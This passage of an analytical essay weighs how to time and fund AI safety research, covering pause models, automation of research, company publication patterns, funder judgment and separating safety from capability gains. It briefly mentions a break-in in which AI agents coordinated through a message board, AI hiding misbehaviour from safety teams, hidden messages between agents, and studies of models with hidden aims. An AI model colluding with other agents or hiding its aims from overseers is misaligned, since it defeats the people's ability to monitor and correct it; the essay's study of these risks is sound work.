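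This plan would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe at that minimum productivity. Customers would get nothing for thirty months, and I find it hard to imagine a company surviving that. If the government could rule out any productivity below 1, a milder version would need only seven and a half months of pure safety research, and customers would lose about 4% of the value of five years' services.

The result depends heavily on the guess that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40%. If it would lower the risk only to 60%, refitting the equations in the same way, with the same ceiling, cuts the monthly gain from 8.3% to about 3.6% and raises the minimum learning time to 31.5 months. Only thirty months are available, so the two promises could not both be kept even if the new guess were exactly right. The result also depends on the permitted delay. If a rival could catch up in six months instead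 of twelve, the year-long plan would become a six-month one and would need a productivity of about 0.91.

Gan also assumes, in his plan's favor, that what researchers learn from the first model protects people just as well from the last model, that the danger ends when the period does, that the laboratory obeys, and that outside assessors can measure the monthly danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, I doubt that last assumption most.

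A government could promise only a ceiling on risk and let the delay vary. In Gan's simulation, the laboratory would then fall 12 months behind if safety research were as productive as he expects, 25 months behind at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter. Alternatively, the government could fix how much computing power goes to each use, which would make the dates certain but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research does nothing, however, slowing down can increase the risk. A rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with each dangerous model for longer.

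### Should the effort come early or late?

A month's pause for safety research lowers the total danger by roughly mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained in that month, A is the danger still to come, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running. At the start of the 18 months, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The reduction then shrinks, because there is less danger left for new knowledge to reduce and the model running by then is more dangerous. After about month 16 it is negative, so pausing raises the total danger.

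The nearsightedness Ord describes could change this conclusion, because researchers might learn much faster from stronger models, or find that half of what they learned from early ones no longer applies. Gan tests both possibilities for a twelve-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research.

| Safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Chance of catastrophe, down from 75% |
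|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where it gains just three points over pausing immediately. A laboratory that paused at a slightly wrong time would still get most of the benefit.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours the opposite order in many cases. He would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This makes sense if safety research is much more productive once researchers can study the finished system. But a late pause can't undo earlier harm, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. People who follow this advice would need to contain the system long before they reach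 AGI.

A laboratory can also favour early safety research without pausing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses nearly the same equations but limits how much customers may lose. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, the laboratory can raise the constant share of computing power it spends on safety research from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale, customers lose the same amount but the chance falls to 51%.

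The best ratio of computing power for safety to computing power for customers, s/i, is proportional to (σA/v)², where v measures how much customers value a share of the computing power. Over time, A falls because less danger remains, while v rises because there are more chips and each chip runs a better model. So the ratio should fall. It could rise only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough.

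This result comes partly from an assumption in the equations. A 5% share of the computing power is eight times larger at the end than at the start, yet Gan assumes that safety researchers learn no more from it in a month. He also tests a version in which the benefit to safety research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses. In that version, the growth in chips no longer favours early spending, but the shrinking danger ahead and the improving models still do.

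Gan also considers whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives people more time to learn but delays the finished system. The better source depends partly on how much customers would gain at the end, when capability research no longer needs its share. In his basic case, customers should give up the computing power if they could use more than 63.5% of the total at that point. But the answer changes if a laboratory normally spends more than about 64% of its computing on research. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests slowing capability research but doesn't quite prove the case, because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

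### What if AI speeds up capability research first?

In both of Gan's papers, AI makes capability research up to ten times faster but, in the basic case, doesn't speed up safety research at all. This assumption is one reason early safety work looks so good in them. Whether the assumption is realistic depends on which kind of research AI learns to do first.

The order of safety and capability research affects the *safety tax*, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by making a system safe instead of building an unsafe one of the same capability. Suppose the next model needs 20 months of capability research and 15 months of safety research, and two teams work side by side. The safety team finishes first, so safety causes no delay. If AI then makes only the capability team ten times faster, the model is ready after 2 months, but the company has to wait another 13 for the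 safety research before using it. If AI makes both teams ten times faster, the safety research takes six weeks and again causes no delay.

The tax probably also changes as AI gets more capable. It might be fairly low for systems about as clever as people, since they would struggle to gather power without anyone noticing. It might be low again for very advanced systems, if researchers have by then found out how to build AI that needs little supervision. The tax could be highest in between, when AI is somewhat better than people at many things and has automated some kinds of research far more than others. The later drop is speculative, because a new kind of AI could make earlier methods useless. But if there is a peak, people should do as much safety work as they can before they reach it.

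*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how long the tasks are, how much the work depends on new ideas and how easily people can tell whether they are making progress. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated each area. The final scores are weighted averages in which the AI ratings count for somewhat less, and a higher score means that the work should be easier for AI to speed up.

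| Safety research | Score | Capability research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that lets models carry out long tasks | 7.35 |
| Containing models that may be misaligned | 5.78 | Cheaper training and use of models | 7.09 |
| Understanding what happens inside models | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Supervising models cleverer than their supervisors | 4.76 | Later stages of training | 6.21 |
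| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Better methods for the first stage of training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

The biggest difference between capabilities and safety research is how quickly researchers get feedback. Someone who makes training cheaper can see the saving at once, but it may take years to find out whether a new theory of alignment is right. Companies also have more reason to automate the work that makes money. But safety research has the large advantage of depending less on scarce computing power, so extra AI workers can do more for it.

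The forecaster spent about a week on this and asks readers to take it lightly. Changing most of the weights wouldn't affect the order much, but two large effects nearly cancel, because feedback favours capability about as much as computing power favours safety. If computing power had a weight of 5.5 instead of 2.5, safety would have come out slightly ahead. The scores also don't convert into time, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean two years or two weeks. The forecaster notes that AI might become good at everything almost at once.

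A reader raised the better objection that once AI can do work that takes people weeks, capability researchers may have to run a new model on tasks that long to tell whether it is better. Many alignment experiments could still use tasks lasting minutes or hours. The forecaster was willing to defer to this reader, but doubted that the objection applied to every kind of capability research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up, because safety is harder to measure and an AI might hide its misbehaviour. But it notes that nobody knows whether AI is currently helping safety teams less than other teams. It recommends that companies compare the two with tests and staff surveys, and ideally with experiments that assign AI tools at random. The experiments would be worth the trouble because people can misjudge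 how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Even if capability research speeds up first, the forecaster suggests that a company with a new model could use it only for safety research for a month before using it to build a successor. Researchers can also prepare now by writing detailed project plans and restating vague safety problems so that solutions can be clearly scored. Ord would probably approve of both kinds of preparation, since they make later labour more productive without requiring anyone to guess exactly what the final system will look like. But better research tools could also help capability teams, so a laboratory that wants the benefit for safety would have to keep some of them to itself.

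### What does waiting cost?

If safety research delays superintelligence, people may die whom it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without a risky operation.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because nobody's risk of death would exceed that of a healthy 20-year-old today. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait five years.

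Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. In that case, people should keep waiting while another year of research lowers the risk of a failed launch by more than it adds to their risk of dying first. A simplified calculation with his figures of 40 and 1,400 years and a starting risk of 50% illustrates this.

| Share of the remaining risk that each year of research removes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
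|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, as Bostrom also finds. If research is very slow, people gain too little by waiting, and if it is very fast, they soon have what they need. The best delays he finds are usually under ten years, and they get longer if people care less about the distant future. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

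Even counted this way, a productive year of delay saves far more lives than it loses. About 62 million people die each year at the present rate, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the chance of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 points. Gan is counting loss of control, which might not kill everyone, but 60 points is 80 times the threshold. If the pause lowered the chance by only a hundredth as much, it would no longer save lives on balance.

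Damon Binder studied a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, a technique that lowers the risk from 90% to 40% might lead a reckless developer to launch.

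The strongest objection to Bostrom's numbers is that they count only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Replying to similar criticism in the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom said that he doesn't hold this view all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question. Counting future generations would change the answer a great deal. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if everyone who might ever live counts, even a very long delay can be right if it lowers the risk of extinction.

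## Is ranking research by its expected safety effects better than ignoring them?

Any plan for spreading safety research over time assumes that people can tell which research will make AI safer. When Byrnes argued for faster brain mapping, he wrote that such choices depend on predicting complicated and deeply uncertain futures, and that the best people can hope for is to do better than chance. He was optimistic that they could clear this "low bar". That may be enough for a funder who supports many projects, because small improvements in each choice add up.

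But hardly anyone who ignores safety effects chooses research at random. A scientist picks a project because it interests her or will help her career, and a company picks one because it will improve a product. Ranking research by its safety effects has to lead to better choices than those motives do, and they may already favour research that improves safety or research that reduces it.

### What do companies choose to study?

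*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes only work on avoiding large-scale accidents and misuse, and sorts the 80 papers by area.

| Area of safety research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
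| Understanding what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or aims | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 |
| Dangers from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
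| Keeping a model harmless even if it has bad aims | 0 |

Four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues explain much of this by what a company gains from each kind of work. Human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful, so a company would study it even if it didn't care about safety. Stopping an AI from seeking power could make it less useful, because customers will pay for an AI that plans ahead and pursues a goal persistently. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may be easier to sue, since it can't claim it didn't know about the danger. And if several companies' systems cause an accident together, people may not know whom to blame, so no company has much reason to prevent it.

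Delaney and colleagues warned that research on interacting systems might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities supported it. The warning looks more important after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents used a message board to help each other. The count of zero is a little unfair to DeepMind, which had done related work that the search missed. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to stay away from deliberately misbehaving models, though they thought Anthropic might continue. Anthropic did, and in March 2025 it published a study in which it gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams of researchers to find it. But within months OpenAI was also studying deliberately misaligned models. The forecasts therefore have a mixed record, and there are too few to estimate how often such judgments are right.

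*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research by five AI companies and six American universities up to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of the universities'. Companies evidently don't abandon safety research altogether for commercial reasons. But they increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction to AI. These figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, which probably missed some papers.

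Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the best data about harm to their users and have the least reason to publish it. One result is that only four papers in the collection studied moderation and filtering, even though companies use content filters widely.

Safety research has nevertheless grown quickly without anyone ranking all the projects. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts accepted papers at ten major conferences and finds that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Some funders favoured safety, but many researchers probably joined because the subject had become interesting and good for their careers. These motives can leave large gaps. *Brainrot* (2026) finds that only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to mental health and thinking skills, such as addiction and the loss of abilities that people stop practising. It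 puts the share of safety papers that year at about 12%, nearly twice the other figure, even though the two counts share several conferences, so they must define safety quite differently.

Published papers also can't show how much of a company's total effort goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate this from the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that Anthropic's safety share was falling. Readers replied that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, and that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. A company could therefore publish mostly safety research while spending most of its money on capabilities research.

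### How accurate does a judge have to be?

Suppose 100 projects apply for funding and the funder can pay for 50. Half of the projects would help safety by one unit each, and half would harm it. A judge who is right 60% of the time approves 30 of the 50 helpful projects and 20 of the 50 harmful ones. The table gives the average result for several ways of choosing.

| Method | Helpful projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Total if each harm counts −1 | Total if each harm counts −3 |
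|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25 | 25 | 0 | −50 |
| Judge right 45% of the time | 22.5 | 27.5 | −5 | −60 |
| Judge right 60% of the time | 30 | 20 | +10 | −30 |
| Judge right 75% of the time | 37.5 | 12.5 | +25 | 0 |

If harm and benefit are the same size, any judge who does better than chance improves safety. But if the harm is three times as large as the benefit, the 60% judge does 20 units better than random choice and still leaves the world less safe than funding nothing would. Meeting Byrnes's standard therefore shows that a judge does better than chance, but not that the funder should pay for everything the judge approves.

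Let p be the probability that a project helps, b the size of the benefit and h the size of the harm. The expected effect is pb − (1 − p)h, which is positive when

p > h/(b + h).

If a project's potential harm and benefit are equal, it must have a more than 50% chance of helping for its expected effect to be positive. That threshold rises to 75% if the harm would be three times the benefit, and to about 91% if it would be ten times.

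Harm from research may often matter more than missed benefits, because a funder who wrongly rejects a good idea can fund it the next year, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous finding after publication. But if the finding is profitable, someone else might have published it soon anyway.

The value of p depends on which projects apply as well as on the judge's accuracy. If 80 of the 100 projects would help, the judge who is right 60% of the time approves 48 helpful projects and 8 harmful ones, so an approved project has an 86% chance of helping. This is well above the 75% threshold, which the same judge would exceed whenever more than two thirds of the applicants were helpful. A funder may therefore gain more by inviting proposals on well-chosen safety problems than by finding a slightly better judge.

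The example also overstates the benefit, since most research probably has almost no effect on AI safety. If only 10 of the 100 projects help, 10 harm and the rest do neither, a judge who is right 60% of the time gains 2 units instead of 10. The funder might lose more than that by passing over better science.

To include this loss, let s be how much more valuable the project is as ordinary science than whatever else the money would have paid for, measured in the same units. The project is then worth funding when

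p > (h − s)/(b + h).

Suppose a project would either help safety by one unit or harm it by one unit. If it is as good as the alternative scientifically, it needs at least a 50% chance of helping to be worth choosing. It needs at least 75% if it is half a unit worse as science, and 25% if it is half a unit better. A funder who gave up a promising malaria vaccine for a project with a 60% chance of slightly helping AI safety would probably be making a mistake.

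### Would someone else do the work?

Another funder or company may take up a project that the funder declines, a possibility left out so far. *Replaceability* is the extent to which others would do a piece of work if a given person or funder didn't.

The ranking of projects can change once a funder considers which work would happen anyway. Suppose a project on human feedback is worth three units, but there is a 90% chance that companies would do it without a charity's help. A charity that pays for it adds only 0.3 units on average. If a project on interacting AI systems is worth one unit and has only a 20% chance of happening without the charity, funding it adds 0.8 units on average. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders avoid this kind of duplication. Work that companies neglect may still have other funders. The companies had published only two papers on AI that is safe by design,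 but the British government was already putting £59 million into one version of the idea.

Replaceability also applies to harmful projects, which can justify funding riskier research. Suppose a helpful project has a 20% chance of happening without the funder and a harmful one has an 80% chance, because harmful projects tend to be profitable. The funder is then responsible for 0.8 of the helpful project's benefit but only 0.2 of the harmful project's harm. If the harm is three times the benefit, the chance of helping needed to justify funding a project falls from 75% to 0.6/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 43%.

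Any AI company can use this argument to excuse almost anything by saying that a rival would do it otherwise. But the rival would often do it a year later, and that year can matter a lot if safeguards aren't ready. If ten laboratories each go ahead because they expect the others to, they may together cause an outcome that none of them wanted. Before discounting a project's harm because someone else would do the work anyway, a funder should probably be able to name who would do it and roughly when.

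### What if informed people disagree about which research is harmful?

Better judges need some agreement about what protects people. Nielsen doubts there is enough, and gives five examples of technologies that thoughtful people classify in opposite ways.

| Technology | Why it might protect people | Why it might endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for retaliating after a nuclear attack | They deter others from attacking | They let one country devastate another |
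| A missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | A country that feels safe behind it may strike first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They may help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use them to control people |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could protect its own side and then spread the germ |
| Geoengineering | It may limit climate change | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon |

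Nielsen finds that many people deny these cases are ambiguous, yet some think brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective and others think they are obviously dangerous. If informed people split evenly on a question with two possible answers, half of them are wrong, however confident they are. A funder who followed a randomly chosen expert on such a question would do no better than by tossing a coin.

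People could disagree in the same way about Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting, which included superintelligence and surveillance. Many people regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen wonders whether people classify technologies according to which danger they have heard most about. In 2002 the public worried about nanotechnology, so superintelligence could look like a remedy. He also says he increasingly finds it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for protecting people, so his own classification may be shifting back.

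Some people even think ordinary safety research makes the world less safe. One reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* argued that the world would be slightly safer if AI companies had no safety teams, because the teams' work could not prevent extinction and the companies would be easier to shut down without them. This view is extreme but coherent, and it depends on a prediction about politics that no technical reviewer is well placed to check.

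Nielsen chose his examples because they were ambiguous, so they do not show that judgments about safety are hopeless. He thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and he also calls flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety clear cases. Most of the disagreements in his table are about who will control a technology and what they will do with it, which a funder can sometimes influence. For example, she might decline to fund brain-computer interfaces in general but pay for work on making them hard to hack, a narrower project that is easier to classify.

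### Can anyone know the long-run effects?

Some philosophers doubt more generally that we can know the overall effects of our actions. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants, many generations later, include Adolf Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known this, and most actions may have vast effects that are just as hidden. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

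Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that, as far as the bandit could tell, killing the woman was just as likely to lead to a future tyrant as sparing her, so these possibilities cancel and he can act on what he does know. She is more troubled by cases where people have specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

AI research often has opposing effects on safety, and their sizes are unknown. A method for seeing what happens inside a model might reveal a dangerous aim, or it might help developers build a stronger model. Not knowing the sizes of these effects doesn't justify assuming they are equal. A careful funder might be able to say only that a project has between a 40% and a 70% chance of helping. If helping counts as +1 and harming as −1, the project's expected value is between −0.2 and +0.4, and on some philosophical views she may either fund it or decline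 it. She should still fund a project with a range of 55% to 80%, because its expected value is positive throughout that range.

The history of refrigeration shows how a judgment can be wrong even when the evidence is good. Early refrigerators often used ammonia, which is poisonous. Around 1930 chemists introduced CFCs, which are barely toxic and don't burn. Nielsen cites the switch as a case of the market reducing risk, which it did for people with refrigerators at home. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. An honest safety panel in 1930 would have ranked CFCs very highly, and no reasonable amount of further study then would have changed its mind. But people kept checking, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to cut production. People avoided the worst outcome because the damage was slow enough for them to notice and respond.

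Cluelessness about the distant future is a weak reason to ignore safety effects. A scientist who follows her curiosity knows no more about that future than one who tries to rank projects by their effects. If the effects really were unknowable, both methods would do equally well on safety, and a funder could skip the ranking and choose the best science. The doubt is also strongest for effects over centuries. Someone deciding what to fund for AI safety mostly needs to predict what will help over the next few decades, which is still hard but much easier.

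A funder can also prepare for more than one future. *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* gives the example of someone in 1870 guessing whether flying machines would resemble birds, airships or neither. Each guess would have been partly right, since the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds, used propellers as airships did, and added much of their own. Byrnes likewise wants researchers to prepare for several kinds of AGI. If they do, it matters less which kind they think most likely, so a funder has reason not to put her whole budget into the top-ranked project.

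### Do judges favour their own fields?

Someone who has spent ten years on a subject may sincerely believe that it matters more than it does. Byrnes relies on data about the brain's wiring in his work and favours collecting more of it. Strauss and colleagues work at the AI Disclosures Project, and disclosure is one of the areas they found neglected. Delaney and colleagues looked for gaps in preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, so they didn't count addiction among the missing topics.

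They may still be right, since people often join an organisation because they have already noticed that a problem is neglected. But a charity that consulted only Delaney and colleagues might fund research on interacting agents, while one that consulted only Strauss and colleagues might study chatbots used in hospitals, and both could believe they had followed the evidence on neglected research.

Excluding experts from decisions about their own fields might make those decisions worse. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were more biased towards projects in their own area but also better informed about them. The benefit of their extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found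 the opposite bias in an experiment with medical research proposals, where reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise.

Both studies were about the quality of medical research, and effects on AI safety may be harder to judge. The studies suggest a funder shouldn't assume that insiders inflate their scores. She might ask insiders to explain how a project would affect safety, then let people from several fields judge how convincing the explanation is.

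### How can a funder do better than one mediocre judge?

Nielsen recommends getting independent evaluations from diverse sources and repeating them regularly. Independence makes agreement between judges more informative. Suppose harm counts three times as much as benefit, so a project is worth funding only if it has more than a 75% chance of helping. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three will approve a helpful project 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and a harmful one 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If half the proposed projects are helpful, one that all three judges approve has a 77% chance of helping, which is just enough to justify funding it.

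The funder would then pay for about 14 of the original 100 projects, and the total would be +1.2 instead of the −30 she got with one judge. A majority vote would need eleven independent judges to meet the same standard. Unanimity works with fewer judges because it makes the funder much more cautious, though she also turns down most of the good projects.

Real judges are rarely independent. If they have read the same essays and trained in the same few places, they will share many mistakes, and three of them may be little better than one. Choosing judges from different backgrounds therefore matters for accuracy as well as fairness.

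A funder can also limit the ranking to projects with a clear mechanism, meaning a chain of steps by which the work would change how developers build or check AI. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about 20 projects with a clear mechanism and guesses about 80 others, so she is right 58% of the time overall. Half the projects in each group are helpful and half are harmful. If a helpful project counts +1 and a harmful one −3, funding everything she approves gives a total of −34. If the funder ignores her guesses and follows her only on the 20 clear cases, she approves nine helpful projects and one harmful one, and the total rises to +6 even though she knows no more than before.

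An explanation of how a project will improve safety should be specific enough to criticize. "This will improve our understanding of AI" is too vague. A better explanation is that the project will produce a test for hidden messages between agents, that companies can run the test cheaply, and that they would stop an experiment because of its results. A critic can then ask whether agents could evade the test, or whether a company would stop.

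A funder can also pay for research into which projects to favour, such as more analyses like Byrnes's of brain mapping. With equal stakes, a funder who judges correctly 60% of the time gains an average of 0.2 units per funded project, or 10 units from 50 projects. If a study raised her accuracy to 65%, the average gain would be 0.3 units, and 34 projects would yield 10.2. She could give up almost a third of her projects to pay for the study and still gain slightly more. Nielsen suggests looking at which past technologies had surprising effects, and this seems a sensible place to start.

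But the 60% figure is invented. No one seems to have measured how often people correctly predict whether a research project will make AI safer, and nobody can rerun history without the project to check. Prediction markets, which Nielsen also mentions, have the same problem, because a market can't pay out on whether a project prevented a catastrophe. It could pay out on whether two companies adopt a safety method within three years, or whether other researchers use a new result mainly to improve performance. Funders could record such forecasts now, including forecasts about projects they reject. A judge who does badly on these questions probably shouldn't be trusted to predict a project's effect on safety, which is harder.

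### When is it better to ignore safety effects?

Ignoring safety effects is better when ordinary motives already favor safe projects more reliably than a judge would. Nielsen argues that markets are good at safety when a danger affects customers quickly and obviously, as air crashes do. If market pressures selected projects as well as a judge who is right 65% of the time, they would produce a total of +15 in the example with equal stakes. A funder who replaced them with a judge who is right 60% of the time would lower the total to +10, even though that judge does better than chance.

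Markets do much less to promote safety when harm comes late, is hard to measure or falls on people who never bought the product. If choosing projects by profit then yields the safer one about 45% of the time, choosing at random would be better. Catastrophic risks from AI are harms of this kind, so the case for considering research's effects on safety is fairly strong, even though predictions of those effects may be poor.

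It is also better to ignore expected safety effects when the research is very far from any use. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory. Within forty years it had become the basis of a new kind of encryption, which armies and banks wanted. A committee ranking theorems about prime numbers by their effects on security would have wasted its time and might have discouraged good mathematicians. Safety effects are also worth ignoring when they are likely to be tiny compared with the differences in scientific quality, even if a judge can predict them slightly better than chance.

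If researchers learn that funders reward safety, some will describe whatever they already wanted to do as safety research. Reviewers then have to work out which descriptions are true, and they could judge safety effects less accurately than they did when nobody had a reason to persuade them. A funder who can't check the claims might do better to choose research by its scientific quality and rely on strict tests of the finished system, provided someone runs those tests.

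Ignoring safety effects is a poor response when a funder judges them badly but the possible harm is large. In the example where harm counts three times as much, a funder who decides the question is too hard and funds projects anyway is choosing at random, which gives −50. If she thinks the projects could be that dangerous and has no useful way to tell the good ones from the bad, she should spend the money on something else.

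## How can a project's effect on safety be measured apart from its effect on capability?

Funders could choose safety research more reliably if they could measure what earlier projects had achieved. One way to do this is to compare an AI model's scores on a safety test before and after researchers change it. But more capable models often score higher on safety tests, so a higher score may only mean that the model became more capable.

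Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a stricter test, that safety research should improve safety by more than increased capability would have anyway. They argue that a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage, so the overall effect on safety is unclear when a project raises both safety scores and general ability.

### The example of anomaly detection

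Anomaly detection means identifying inputs that are unlike the training data. If a program trained to recognise animals receives a photograph of a mushroom, it should flag the picture as unfamiliar instead of labelling it a hedgehog. People could use similar methods to spot misuse of an AI system, or strange behaviour by the system itself.

Hendrycks and Mazeika compared image models' anomaly detection with their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better. Researchers could therefore raise the detection score just by training a better image model, which would be no safer than expected for its accuracy. But they could also improve detection without much change in accuracy.

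One way to write the test is as a subtraction. Let ΔS be a project's change in the safety score, ΔC its change in the capability score, and β the safety gain that normally comes with each point of capability. The extra safety is then

ΔS − βΔC.

These invented projects illustrate it, with β at 0.5.

| Project | Change in accuracy | Change in anomaly detection | Change expected from accuracy | Extra safety |
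|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +10 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| New detector | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Larger model with new detector | +10 | +8 | +5 | +3 |

The larger model raises the detection score more than the new detector does, but adds no extra safety. Combining them adds as much extra safety as the detector alone, but also adds a lot of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the detector alone, since their more cautious advice is to avoid raising general capability at all. They also write about improving a safety-capabilities ratio, but the new detector's change in capability is zero, so a ratio of these changes would require dividing by zero.

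They offer researchers a form to fill in about each project. Its section on capability has six questions, here in simpler words:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capability?
- How might it speed up general capability or bring catastrophe closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or following clear instructions?
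- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how good people are at the skill in question?
- Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities?

Researchers write answers to the first two questions and tick boxes for the other four, where a tick is a warning sign.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a detector on many varied anomalies so that it gets better at spotting new kinds. They answered that the method introduced no fundamentally new machine-learning techniques and that anomaly detection mostly doesn't affect general capability. They admitted that the method might one day help developers pick more useful training examples, but saw little sign of this so far. They also admitted that authoritarian governments could use it to entrench themselves.

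The form makes people look for harmful effects, but its answers depend on who fills it in. Hendrycks and Mazeika were assessing their own work, since they were two of the three inventors of Outlier Exposure. Another of their forms covers a safety project, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had made a widely used software library generate text faster, which also helps capability research. They considered this effect small because other tools already offered similar speeds.

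Some researchers object that they need more capable AI to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study plenty of neglected problems, and that safety researchers can let others advance capability and use the results later. This seems right for most safety researchers, since capability research isn't short of people.

### How to build one capability score

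The 2022 test needs a measure of general capability, and no single benchmark (a standard set of tasks with rules for scoring them) provides one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) combines many benchmarks into such a measure, then checks how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks follow it. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

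1. They took 26 chat models and, for a separate analysis, 27 base models, which developers haven't yet trained to hold conversations. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to give it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.
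3. They found the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most between models, which statisticians call the first principal component. This sum is a model's capability score.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree.

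The capability score reduced twelve benchmarks to one number but still captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to +1, when the two rankings are identical. The capability scores below are real, but the two safety tests are invented.

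| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
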